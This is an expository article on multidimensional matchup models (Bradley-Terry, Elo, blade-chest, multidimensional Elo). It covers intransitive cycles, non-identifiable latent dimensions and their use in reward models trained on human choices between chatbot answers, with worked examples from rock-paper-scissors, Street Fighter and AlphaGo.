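# Multidimensional matchup models and what their dimensions say about human values

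## Pairwise comparisons, single scores and cycles

A matchup model is a statistical model that predicts which of two items will win, such as two chess players, football teams, wines at a tasting or chatbot answers to the same question. The oldest and most common matchup models give each item a single number and predict that the item with the higher number will win. But in some games, A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. A single number per item can't account for such a cycle, so multidimensional matchup models give each item several numbers, called a vector. Researchers first built these models for video games, sport and board games, and since 2024 they have applied the same mathematics to people's choices between chatbot answers. This newer use raises the question of whether the numbers a model needs to predict people's preferences stand for things people care about,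 such as honesty or kindness.

### From win probabilities to log-odds

The following win rates for three players, A, B and C, come from a small example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a paper on training language models. A beats C nine times in ten, B beats C two times in three, and A beats B nine times in eleven. Each entry below is the probability that the row player beats the column player.

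| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.18 | – | 0.67 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.33 | – |

Without draws, the two entries for each pair of players add up to 1, so half the table determines the other half.

Probabilities are awkward to add and subtract, since they have to stay between 0 and 1. Statisticians usually convert them to log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), using the natural logarithm. A probability of 9/10 means odds of 9 to 1, and log 9 is about 2.20. An even match has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0, and an underdog has negative log-odds. Applied to every entry, the conversion gives the log-odds matrix:

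| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| B | −1.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| C | −2.20 | −0.69 | 0 |

Every entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal, which makes the table skew-symmetric, or antisymmetric. This is because swapping the two players turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of 1 to 9, and the logarithm of 1/9 is minus the logarithm of 9. The property holds for any players in any game without draws. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, use it to restate the problem of estimating win probabilities as one of estimating a single skew-symmetric matrix. That matrix has three free numbers for three players and 4,950 for a hundred, one for each pair, and few competitions produce enough matches to estimate that many separately.

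### One score per player

The usual remedy is to assume that each player has one underlying strength. In the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, each item has a score r, and the log-odds of a win equal the difference between two scores:

log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B)

A hundred players now need a hundred scores instead of 4,950 numbers. This reduction depends on the strong assumption that two players' odds against a third determine their odds against each other, which the example happens to satisfy. Suppose A and B have never met, and we know only how each fares against C. A's score is 2.20 above C's and B's is 0.69 above C's, so A's must be about 1.50 above B's. Log-odds of 1.50 mean odds of 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 9/11, which is exactly the figure in the table. In terms of odds, the calculation is 9 divided by 2.

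Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, use the same form on a different scale. In the standard version, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If C has a rating of 1500, the odds in the example give B a rating of about 1620 and A a rating of about 1882. After each game, a player's rating changes by a step size multiplied by the difference between the actual and predicted results. With a step size of 32, A gains about 3 points for beating C, the likely result, and loses about 29 for losing.

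Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no predictions, so the level of the scale has no meaning. FIDE (2023), the world chess federation, calls its scale arbitrary in its regulations, which include a table for converting rating differences into expected results. Those conversions can also be wrong. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) cites his earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014, in which results did not follow the federation's table. The federation compressed its ratings in March 2024, after an analysis by its qualification commission.

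A mismatch of this sort need not threaten the ranking, because a ranking only has to predict the favourite in each matchup, while scores also have to predict the odds. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.6. These results are transitive, because the order A, B, C predicts every favourite. But they are not additive. If Bradley-Terry scores match the first two probabilities, the model adds the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C and predicts that A beats C with probability 0.69, so no set of scores gives the exact odds for all three matchups.

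Lee and Chen's "stochastic transitivity" falls between these two conditions. It requires a ranking in which everyone does at least as well against a lower-ranked opponent as against a higher-ranked one. If A beats B with probability 0.9 but beats C, who is weaker than B, with probability 0.6, the condition fails even though A, B, C may still be the right order. A count of "intransitive" triples under this definition can therefore include many that contain no cycle.

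### Rock, paper, scissors

A cycle is a set of items in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the familiar case. To keep the log-odds finite, let each winning move succeed with probability 0.7 instead of always, which gives log-odds of 0.85. Single scores would then have to satisfy three equations:

- r(rock) − r(scissors) = 0.85
- r(scissors) − r(paper) = 0.85
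- r(paper) − r(rock) = 0.85

Adding the three equations gives 0 on the left, because every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, but 2.55 on the right, so no scores can satisfy all three. Dropping the requirement to match the exact odds does not help, because rock would still need a higher score than scissors, scissors a higher score than paper, and paper a higher score than rock.

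*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper on comparing game-playing programs, turns the same reasoning into an exact test. Single scores reproduce a full table of win probabilities if and only if the log-odds around every triple of players sum to zero. For the three players above, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A are 1.50, 0.69 and −2.20, which sum to zero up to rounding. For the softened rock-paper-scissors, the sum is 2.55.

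Software still returns scores for a cyclic game, so the failure is easy to miss. If all pairs meet equally often, rock, paper and scissors get equal ratings and every prediction is 50%. Three evenly matched players would get the same ratings, so the ratings alone don't show whether there is a cycle.

The problem gets worse when some pairs appear in the data more often than others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that standard Bradley-Terry training finds the closest available fit to the true probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. So if rock meets scissors far more often than the other pairs meet, the match schedule alone makes the fit rank rock first, paper second and scissors last, even though paper usually beats rock.

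### Chatbot answers as players

A choice between two chatbot answers has the same form as a match. A person reads a question and two answers, and the answer they prefer wins. If 70% of people would choose the first answer, its log-odds against the second are 0.85. The table of log-odds for a set of answers to that question is skew-symmetric for the same reason as before.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on tasks for which nobody could easily write a scoring rule. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one closer to the goal. A neural network learned to give each clip a reward so that the difference between two rewards predicted the choice. The paper explicitly compares this to chess, where a difference in Elo points predicts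 the result of a game. The robot or program then practised to earn a high predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the method came to be known, uses the same procedure for language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes the standard version. Engineers take a language model and add a small output layer, so that it reads a question with an answer and produces one number instead of more text. This is the reward model. For each human choice, training minimises

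−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

This penalty is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the person's choice. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the penalty is 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the penalty is 2.13, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score well. They now combine this stage with others, including training on problems whose answers a computer can check, but Lambert still attributes much of a model's style, and the subtler preferences that are hard to quantify, to this stage.

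*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows where the analogy with sport is weak by contrasting two uses of the same formula. On a public leaderboard, each player is a whole chatbot. One leaderboard had 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot had played over 26,000 matches on average. In reward modelling, each player is one answer to one question, and it typically plays only one match. Its score has to be estimated from its text, as an analyst might estimate a new team's strength from its line-up before it has played.

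Observing a cycle requires three matches among the same three answers, so a dataset in which every answer appears only once cannot contain one. Any cycle in a model fitted to such data comes from generalising across different answers.

The way developers collect data can rule out cycles in the dataset, however cyclic people's real tastes are. Pukdee and colleagues showed that single scores always fit the resulting preferences if the winning and losing answers to a question come independently from two separate sources, such as a "good" generator and a "bad" one.

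The percentages can also be interpreted in more than one way. In one derivation that Sun and colleagues give, each annotator makes a definite choice based on a personal bias, and the randomness comes from which annotator answers. A figure of 70% may then reflect disagreement between annotators who are each sure of their choice.

### What would make a coordinate a value?

Lambert notes that "value" can mean either a numerical estimate of future reward or a moral or ethical principle in this literature. Here a value is a criterion, such as honesty, that people can name, that stays the same across situations and that affects what they prefer. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which represents each chatbot answer as a vector, comes close to this second meaning. It describes one component of its model as adjusting the importance of aspects such as helpfulness,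 instruction-following and creativity. However, the model learns from choices between answers, and these choices don't record the reasons behind them.

A single score can describe the choices of someone who cares about several things. Suppose a reader judges each answer for honesty and kindness, and always counts honesty twice as much. The weighted total gives each answer one number, which is enough to describe the reader's choices. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point about players, whose separate ratings reduce to ordinary Elo when they are combined with fixed weights. So a model could need only one dimension even though its users hold many values, or need several because of something that isn't a value.

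Four tests help to tell whether a latent dimension, a coordinate inferred from results and not measured directly, has a meaning of its own.

A quantity is identifiable if perfect knowledge of every win probability would determine it uniquely. Bradley-Terry scores are not quite identifiable, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves every win probability unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons and not as an absolute measuring device. The problem is minor for single scores, since the gaps between them remain fixed, but vectors may leave much more undetermined. If one set of vectors has an "honesty" coordinate and another set without one gives exactly the same win probabilities, no amount of comparison data can favour the first.

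Researchers can check whether a dimension is stable by fitting the model again from a different random starting point, or on the other half of the data, and seeing whether a similar dimension reappears. It may not, even if the model is identifiable, because identifiability concerns perfect data. Real datasets are small and noisy, and a fitting program can settle on different solutions. A dimension that reappears could still be an artefact of the program or of the way people collected the data, so its reappearance alone does not show what it means.

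An interpretation of a coordinate can be tested against an independent measurement. If the coordinate seems to represent honesty, fact-checkers could count the false statements in each answer without seeing which answers people preferred. Agreement between their counts and the coordinate would be evidence for that interpretation, but it could mislead if, for instance, the more accurate answers were also longer and the coordinate was tracking length.

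A researcher can test a coordinate by changing the thing it is supposed to measure. For honesty, the researcher can insert a false statement into an answer, keeping the length, tone and everything else as close to the original as possible. The coordinate should move, and the model should correctly predict how people's choices shift. The researcher can then make the answer longer without making it any less true. If the coordinate moves just as far, it was not measuring honesty.

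## The blade-chest model of video games and tennis

Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims, computer scientists at Cornell University, designed the blade-chest model for games in which a single score per player cannot explain the results. They described it in *Modeling Intransitivity in Matchup and Comparison Data* (2016). Each player has two vectors, a blade that stands for attack and a chest that stands for vulnerability. In a fighting game, for example, a character's blade might work well against slow opponents while its chest leaves it vulnerable to fast ones. However, many different sets of blades and chests give exactly the same win probabilities, and the best attacker in one set may not be the best in another.

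### Blades, chests and planes

In the inner-product version of the model,

log-odds that A beats B = blade(A)·chest(B) − blade(B)·chest(A)

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. A has the advantage if the dot product of A's blade and B's chest is larger than the dot product of B's blade and A's chest. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the log-odds, so the table of log-odds is skew-symmetric, as it has to be.

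If blades and chests have d coordinates each, every player has 2d latent dimensions. Each blade coordinate forms a plane with the matching chest coordinate. In that plane, a player at (x1, x2) has an advantage of x1·y2 − x2·y1 over a player at (y1, y2). The model adds up the advantages from all d planes.

One plane is enough for a cycle, as Gu, Duan and Kashima, in *An Intransitivity Model for Matchup and Pairwise Comparison*, point out. These numbers reproduce the softened rock-paper-scissors, where each winning move has log-odds of 0.85:

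| | Blade | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 0.85 |
| Paper | −1 | −0.85 |

- Rock against scissors: 1 × 0.85 − 0 × 0 = 0.85
- Scissors against paper: 0 × (−0.85) − (−1) × 0.85 = 0.85
- Paper against rock: (−1) × 0 − 1 × (−0.85) = 0.85

The model can also include an ordinary strength score for each player, which adds r(A) − r(B) to the log-odds. The score is optional because a plane can also represent strength. If every player has a chest of 1, the formula reduces to blade(A) − blade(B), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Chen's software includes the score by default, and setting the number of dimensions to zero leaves only the Bradley-Terry model.

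There is also a distance version, which treats blades and chests as points in space:

log-odds that A beats B = ‖blade(B) − chest(A)‖² − ‖blade(A) − chest(B)‖²

In the distance version, A has the advantage if A's blade is closer to B's chest than B's blade is to A's. Expanding the squared distances gives twice the inner-product formula plus s(A) − s(B), where s(A) = ‖chest(A)‖² − ‖blade(A)‖². The distance version is therefore the inner-product version with a built-in strength score that depends on the lengths of the vectors. If each player also has a free strength score, the two versions can produce exactly the same tables. Gu and colleagues nevertheless report that the inner-product version predicts better in practice. When both versions include free scores, that difference can only come from how they are fitted.

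### A forerunner and a generalization

Statisticians had already tried using two numbers per item. In 2005 David Causeur and François Husson published a version of the Bradley-Terry model that gives each item a two-dimensional worth, so an analyst can plot the items on a chart. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, motivates such models by noting that items may have several relevant aspects and that different aspects may prevail in different comparisons. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) identifies two weaknesses in the 2005 model. Its likelihood is not convex, so a fitting program may miss the best solution, and researchers had established very little about when the model produces cycles. Gu and colleagues add that Causeur and Husson tested it only on very small datasets.

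A later model generalizes blade-chest. Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, give each player a single vector and let the program learn how the coordinates interact. If a and b are the vectors of players A and B,

log-odds that A beats B = aᵀΣb + aᵀΓa − bᵀΓb

All players share the matrices Σ and Γ. Σ, which must be skew-symmetric, produces the interaction between two players, while Γ turns each player's vector into a strength score. The paper recovers the inner-product blade-chest model by stacking each player's blade vector on top of their chest vector, choosing a particular Σ and shrinking Γ to zero.

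The generalized model adds only strength scores to the bare blade-chest model. A linear change of coordinates turns any skew-symmetric Σ into the blade-chest pattern, and aᵀΓa is a single number for each player, which acts as a strength score. A blade-chest model with d planes and free strength scores can therefore produce any table that a generalized model with vectors of length 2d can.

### Why the model can fit any table

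Chen and Joachims proved that the model can represent any table of win probabilities if it has enough dimensions. One simple construction uses as many dimensions as there are players. Each player's chest is 1 in that player's own position and 0 everywhere else, and each player's blade is half of that player's row in the log-odds matrix. Then blade(A)·chest(B) is half of A's log-odds against B, and blade(B)·chest(A) is half of B's log-odds against A, which is the first number with its sign reversed. Subtracting the second from the first gives A's full log-odds against B.

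The model never needs more than half as many dimensions as players, because every skew-symmetric matrix is a sum of parts that each act on a single plane. For example, a hundred players need at most 50 dimensions.

A model with that many dimensions would be useless for prediction, because it could match every past result and still allow any odds between two players who had never met. The analyst has to limit the number of dimensions so that results against shared opponents constrain those odds. Chen's software uses two dimensions by default, and its example command fits five to a file of tennis results.

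Fitting works much as it does for Bradley-Terry. The program starts with a set of vectors and adjusts them in small steps to make the observed results more probable, stopping when further steps bring almost no improvement. By default, it trains on 50% of the records, uses 20% for validation, such as choosing settings, and tests predictions on the remaining 30%. The user can also add a penalty (regularization) that discourages certain vectors, such as very long ones.

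### Tests against a single score

Gu and colleagues tested the model on artificial data in which cycles were certain to occur. They gave 100 imaginary players random blades and chests in one, three, five or seven dimensions, but no strength scores, and simulated 500 to 2,000 training matches. The blade-chest model predicted new matches better than Bradley-Terry. This shows that the fitting procedure can recover useful information about cycles from a moderate number of matches, at least when the model's assumptions are exactly right.

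The results were much weaker on real data. Duan and colleagues compared the models on sushi preferences, joke ratings, an election and the fighting game Street Fighter IV. The table below gives the percentage of held-out results each model predicted correctly, with the spread the paper reports.

| Data | Items | Bradley-Terry | Blade-chest | Generalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, small set | 10 | 65.49 ± 0.21 | 65.51 ± 0.38 | 65.51 ± 0.27 |
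| Sushi, large set | 100 | 65.82 ± 0.77 | 65.91 ± 0.51 | 65.93 ± 0.58 |
| Jokes | 100 | 62.36 ± 0.28 | 62.42 ± 0.35 | 62.43 ± 0.19 |
| Election | 16 | 65.31 ± 0.38 | 65.33 ± 0.43 | 65.35 ± 0.55 |
| Street Fighter IV | 35 | 53.29 ± 0.44 | 53.29 ± 0.62 | 53.55 ± 0.80 |

The blade-chest model's largest gain over a single score is 0.09 percentage points, and it gains nothing on Street Fighter IV. The generalized model does 0.26 points better there. All these gains are smaller than the reported spreads. A gain this small could still be real if it appeared in every split of the data, but the averages and spreads alone don't show whether it did.

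Duan and colleagues argue that accuracy can hide cycles, using a made-up example with five players and eight matchups. A model with a single ranking picks the wrong favourite in two of the eight, but those two account for just 6 of the 96 matches. Its accuracy is therefore 64.6%, against 66.7% for a model that picks every favourite correctly. The example is a good reason not to conclude from similar accuracies that a game has no cycles, but it isn't evidence that the extra dimensions found any in the real data.

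They also counted the items that belonged to at least one rock-paper-scissors triple in the raw results, and found 34 of the 35 Street Fighter characters and 92 of the 100 kinds of sushi in the large set. Chance can produce counts this high. If a coin toss decided the favourite in every pair of 35 characters, each character would belong to about 140 such triples on average. The Street Fighter data contain about eight matches per pair, and no model predicted much better than a coin toss, so many of the observed favourites may be due to chance.

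Data from the online game Dota were even sparser, with 10,442 records for 757 players, or about one for every 27 possible pairs. Duan and colleagues judged these data and a set of film ratings too sparse for a meaningful test of prediction.

Gu and colleagues later compared models on a broader range of data, including sushi, films, elections and video games. The larger improvements came from models that used neural networks, including a neural version of blade-chest that Chen and Joachims had also published in 2016. Gu and colleagues concluded that the neural-network framework contributed more than the choice of matchup formula. Accuracy can therefore improve for reasons that have little to do with cycles. Other researchers have since examined the role of cycles in professional StarCraft II results.

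### One game with three best attackers

A model that predicted well could still have blades and chests without a fixed meaning. In the rock-paper-scissors table above, rock has the largest blade, so a literal reading would make rock the best attacker. But suppose we add twice each move's chest to its blade and leave the chests alone. Or suppose we subtract three times the chest instead:

| | Chest | Original blade | Blade + 2 × chest | Blade − 3 × chest |
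|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scissors | 0.85 | 0 | 1.70 | −2.55 |
| Paper | −0.85 | −1 | −2.70 | 1.55 |

Scissors is now the best attacker in one fit and paper in the other, but all three fits give every winning move log-odds of exactly 0.85. In the second fit, for example, the log-odds of scissors beating paper are 1.70 × (−0.85) − (−2.70) × 0.85 = 0.85. In general, adding k times each move's chest to its blade adds k·chest(A)·chest(B) to both terms of the formula, and these additions cancel because one term is subtracted from the other.

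Doubling every blade and halving every chest also leaves the predictions unchanged, because each product stays the same. So does replacing each move's blade with its chest, and its chest with the negative of its old blade. Rock then goes from having a strong attack and average vulnerability to having an average attack and low vulnerability.

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, proved that the blade-chest model is not identifiable. They studied a broader model of how people choose, in which each option in a set can make the others more or less attractive. With only two options, that model becomes the inner-product blade-chest model.

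The outcome of a match depends only on the difference between A's attack on B and B's attack on A. If A's log-odds of beating B are 2, the attacks could be 2 and 0, which would suggest that A is a strong attacker, or 0 and −2, which would suggest that B is a weak one. More matches between A and B would improve the estimate of the difference but would not separate the two attacks.

Other data could separate them for choices among products or foods. Seshadri and colleagues proved that choices from sets of two different sizes can identify the separate effects of one item on another, provided that people choose from every set of both sizes and at least one size is neither two nor the whole collection. A researcher could therefore ask people to choose among three kinds of sushi as well as two. This isn't possible in singles tennis, where every match has two players. The extra sushi data would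 determine only the products of blades and chests, so doubling all the blades and halving all the chests would not change the model's predictions.

### How many equivalent fits there are

With one plane, each player can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, with its blade as the horizontal coordinate of the tip and its chest as the vertical coordinate. The log-odds between two players equal the area of the parallelogram that their arrows span, with a plus or minus sign for the direction of rotation from one arrow to the other. Any linear change of the drawing that preserves areas and directions of rotation also preserves every prediction. Such a change can stretch one axis while shrinking the other, slant the drawing or rotate it. Four numbers describe a linear change of a plane, and preserving areas imposes one condition, so three numbers remain free.

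The same reasoning works for d planes. Stack each player's blade and chest into one vector z with 2d coordinates, so that

log-odds that A beats B = z(A)ᵀ J z(B), where J = (0, I; −I, 0)

Here I is the d-by-d identity matrix, and the semicolon separates the upper and lower halves of J. If we multiply every player's vector by the same matrix S, the log-odds become z(A)ᵀ SᵀJS z(B). They stay the same for all possible vectors if SᵀJS = J. Mathematicians call a matrix S with this property symplectic.

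S has (2d)² = 4d² entries. Both sides of the condition are skew-symmetric, so it is enough to match the entries above the diagonal, and there are d(2d − 1) of those. These conditions are independent, which leaves

4d² − d(2d − 1) = d(2d + 1)

free parameters. The formula gives 3 for one plane and 36 for four. Of those 36, 16 come from mixing the four blade coordinates with one another while making the opposite adjustment to the chests. Another 10 come from adding combinations of chest coordinates to blades, and the last 10 from adding combinations of blade coordinates to chests.

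Seshadri and colleagues described a smaller family of equivalent fits with two adjustable numbers and noted that it only illustrated a larger set.

We can check the count with 100 players. Fifty planes can represent any table, using 100 coordinates per player, or 10,000 in all. Subtracting the formula's 50 × 101 = 5,050 free parameters leaves 4,950, the number of pairs in the table.

Strength scores add further freedom, because the planes can represent part of what a score represents. For example, adding 1 to every chest in the original rock-paper-scissors fit and giving rock a score of −1, scissors 0 and paper 1 leaves the predictions unchanged. The strength scores then rank paper first, even though no move is better overall than the others. A standard form, such as the one in multidimensional Elo, removes most of this freedom.

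Perfect data would determine every win probability, every cycle and the smallest number of planes that can produce the table, but not which directions in those planes count as attack and which as vulnerability.

### What regularization changes

A penalty can narrow down which set of vectors a fitting program returns. Seshadri and colleagues recommend penalizing the sum of squares, which favours small numbers. They show its effect on the table of separate attacks when the number of dimensions is unlimited. For a matchup with log-odds of 2, attacks of 2 and 0 have squares that add up to 4, as do attacks of 0 and −2. Attacks of 1 and −1 have squares that add up to only 2, so a very small penalty leads to this solution. It always divides the log-odds equally between one player's strong attack and the other's weak one, whatever happened in the game.

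Penalizing the squares of the blades and chests themselves leaves more freedom. In rock-paper-scissors, the smallest possible sum of squares is about 2.94, compared with 3.45 for the original fit and 12.6 for the fit that added twice the chest. It occurs when the three moves are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 0.99. But rotating the circle changes neither the sum nor the predictions. In one position, rock has a blade of 0.99 and a chest of 0, so it looks like a pure attacker. After a quarter turn, it has a blade of 0 and a chest of 0.99, so it looks like the most vulnerable move. With d planes, this penalty leaves d² parameters free, or 1 for one plane and 16 for four. Two runs from different starting points can therefore produce different blades even when their predictions are identical.

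Chen's software offers this penalty, a penalty on the distances between blades and chests, and the sum of the two. The distance penalty is the default type, though its default strength is zero. If it measures the distance between each player's own blade and chest, then alone it does not single out a best fit for the inner-product formula. Replacing each player's blade with the gap between the two vectors (blade minus chest) leaves all predictions unchanged. Dividing every gap by ten and multiplying every chest by ten also leaves them unchanged, but reduces the penalty to a hundredth of its former value. Repeating this step lowers the penalty again, so the vectors the program returns depend on where it started and when it stopped.

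Regularization penalties often improve predictions when data are scarce, but they can also give the fitted vectors properties that reflect the penalty rather than the players. Suppose an analyst penalizes the squares of chests four times as heavily as the squares of blades. Among fits with the same predictions, the one with the lowest penalty has blades twice as large as chests overall. Someone who read the vectors literally might conclude that attack matters more than vulnerability in this game, or the opposite if the analyst had reversed the weights.

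Duan and colleagues nevertheless write that the blade and chest parts "explicitly indicate the physical strength and weakness of player a". They measured how often the models predicted the winner, but did not compare blades with any separate measure of attack.

A researcher could measure how much damage each Street Fighter character's moves do and test whether a weighted combination of the character's blade and chest coordinates predicts it. Replacing the coordinates with an equivalent linear transformation of them would not affect the result, because the weights would adjust. But four planes would give eight coordinates for only 35 characters, so by chance the coordinates would appear to explain about a quarter of the variation in even a meaningless measure.

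## Multidimensional Elo and the cycle among Go programs

Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, gives every player an ordinary rating and a position in one or more planes. It uses the same formula as a blade-chest model with free strength scores. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues added a way to choose among the many equivalent fits. Their method first removes the ranking, then puts whatever remains into planes of a standard form. In results from eight Go programs, the model reproduced a cycle that ordinary Elo missed. The drawback is that the ratings depend on which players are in the table.

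### Skills that add up to one number

If skills always count in the same proportions, they add up to one score per player, as honesty and kindness did for the reader in the earlier example. Suppose one Go program is strong in the opening and another in the endgame, but their weighted totals are equal. Both then have the same odds against any third program, so no number of game results could show that their strengths differ.

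In general, if s is a player's list of skills and w is the list of weights that all players share,

log-odds that A beats B = w·s(A) − w·s(B)

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with w·s as the score. A more complicated rule also reduces to a single score if it gives each player one number that doesn't depend on the opponent. For example, the rule might rate a program by its weakest skill.

A skill needs a plane only if its worth depends on the opponent. Suppose reading (working out sequences of moves) helps more against aggressive programs. The log-odds might then include

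reading(A) × aggression(B) − reading(B) × aggression(A)

which is the formula for a plane. So qualities that everyone wants more of, combined with fixed weights, leave no trace as separate dimensions, however many there are. The extra dimensions record only how players interact. The first plane of a fitted model is therefore not the second most important quality after overall strength, and it may involve qualities that make no difference to a player's average results.

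### Splitting the log-odds matrix

Suppose A beats B with log-odds of 2, B beats C with log-odds of 1, and A and C are evenly matched. The log-odds around the triple sum to 3, so no single scores reproduce them. The mElo ratings are the averages of the rows of the log-odds matrix, including the 0 for each player against itself:

- A: (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 0.67
- B: (−2 + 0 + 1)/3 = −0.33
- C: (0 − 1 + 0)/3 = −0.33

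Row averages are a natural choice of scores because they recover the right ones whenever a single score per player fits the matrix. If every entry equals r(i) − r(j) and the scores sum to zero, the average of row i is r(i). The differences between row averages make up the ranking part of the matrix, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

| Matchup | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
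| A against B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B against C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C against A | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Every row of the cyclic part averages zero, so each player's advantages and disadvantages in it cancel out. The entry for A against B is the sum of the log-odds around the loop from A to B to a third player and back to A, averaged over all choices of third player. A and B count as third players but contribute 0, so the entry here is (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1. For 100 players, the full table has 4,950 free numbers, with 99 in the ranking part and 4,851 in the cyclic part.

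Jiang, Lim and colleagues introduced this way of analysing rankings in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008). They choose the scores that minimise the squared error, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons, so the method also works when some pairs are missing. If all pairs count equally, the best scores are the row averages. The squares then add up as in Pythagoras's theorem. In the example, the squared log-odds total 5, of which the ranking part accounts for 2 and the cyclic part for 3. A large remainder is a sign that no ranking describes the data well, though the ranking may still be reliable for broad comparisons. In one of their illustrations, people don't consistently rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly everyone prefers the second group to the first.

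A game can have a cyclic part even if its players don't form a cycle. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.6. The ranking A, B, C correctly predicts every favourite, but the log-odds around the triple sum to 0.41, which leaves a cyclic part of 0.14 per matchup. The row averages can also put players in the wrong order. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives a four-player game with a consistent ranking that mElo's ranking part does not preserve.

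Ordinary Elo ratings differ slightly from row averages when one score per player can't fit all the results. If all pairs meet equally often, Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total wins equal their actual total. In the example, B can expect 0.85 wins from one game against each opponent and C can expect 0.77, so Elo rates B above C even though their row averages are equal.

### Planes in standard form

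Like any skew-symmetric matrix, the cyclic part is a sum of planes. In the standard form, each plane has a weight λ and two lists, u and v, with one number per player. It contributes

λ × (u(A)·v(B) − v(A)·u(B))

to the log-odds that A beats B. The squares in each list sum to 1, and any two lists are at right angles, meaning that if we multiply them player by player and add the products, we get zero. The planes come in order of weight, and a plane with a larger weight accounts for more of the squared log-odds. An analyst who wants a simpler model keeps only the first few.

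Multiplying both lists by the square root of λ removes the weight from the formula and gives each player a point in the plane. One player's advantage over another is then the product of the two points' distances from the origin and the sine of the angle from the first player's point to the second's. For given distances, the advantage is greatest at a right angle and is zero when the two points lie on the same line through the origin.

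One plane is enough to represent rock-paper-scissors with log-odds of 1 for each winning move. The three moves are points 120° apart at equal distances from the origin. The sine of 120° is 0.866, so the squared distance is 1/0.866, or 1.155.

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1.07 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.54 | 0.93 |
| Paper | −0.54 | −0.93 |

Rock's advantage over scissors is 1.07 × 0.93 − 0 × (−0.54), which is 1 up to rounding. As before, rotation doesn't change any prediction, because the distances and angles stay the same. Rotating by 120° gives paper the highest first coordinate instead of rock, so the order of the moves along an axis has no meaning.

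Balduzzi and colleagues draw two four-player games to contrast a ranking with a cycle. In the first, one score per player fits the results exactly, and the players' points lie on a straight line. In the second, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while the other two matchups are even. The points form the corners of a square around the origin. Larger cyclic games don't always form a regular shape.

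### Predictions and updates

With A at (x1, x2) and B at (y1, y2), the version with one plane predicts

log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + x1·y2 − x2·y1

Further planes add further terms of the same form. As in Elo, the updates depend on the error, which is the actual result minus the predicted one. Each game changes six numbers:

- A's rating rises by 16 × error, and B's rating falls by the same amount.
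- A's point moves by error × (y2, −y1).
- B's point moves by error × (−x2, x1).

Suppose A and B have equal ratings, with A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1) in the plane. A's log-odds of winning are then 1, which is a probability of 0.73. If A wins, the error is 0.27, the points move out to (1.27, 0) and (0, 1.27), and A's advantage in the plane grows to 1.61. If A loses, the error is −0.73, the points move in to (0.27, 0) and (0, 0.27), and the advantage falls to 0.07.

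If every point started at the origin, none would move, because each step is a multiple of the opponent's coordinates. The starting coordinates must therefore be nonzero. They are usually random, and they influence how the final plot is rotated.

A single win changes both the rating and the point, so the updates alone don't separate the ranking from the cycle. To separate them, Balduzzi and colleagues require each list of coordinates to sum to zero and to be at right angles to the others. They also ask for the coordinates to be at right angles to the ratings, which isn't always possible. With three players, at most three nonzero lists can all be at right angles to one another, but the two lists of coordinates, the ratings and a list of ones make four. The A, B, C game above has both a ranking and a cycle, so its two lists of coordinates can't both be at right angles to its ratings.

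### AlphaGo and Zen

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the model on win rates between seven versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and an unrelated program, Zen. Three of the eight programs formed a cycle: an AlphaGo version with a value network, which estimates who is winning; a version with a policy network, which suggests moves; and Zen.

| Matchup | Actual win rate | Elo | mElo, one plane |
|---|---|---|---|
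| Value version beats policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy version beats Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen beats value version | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

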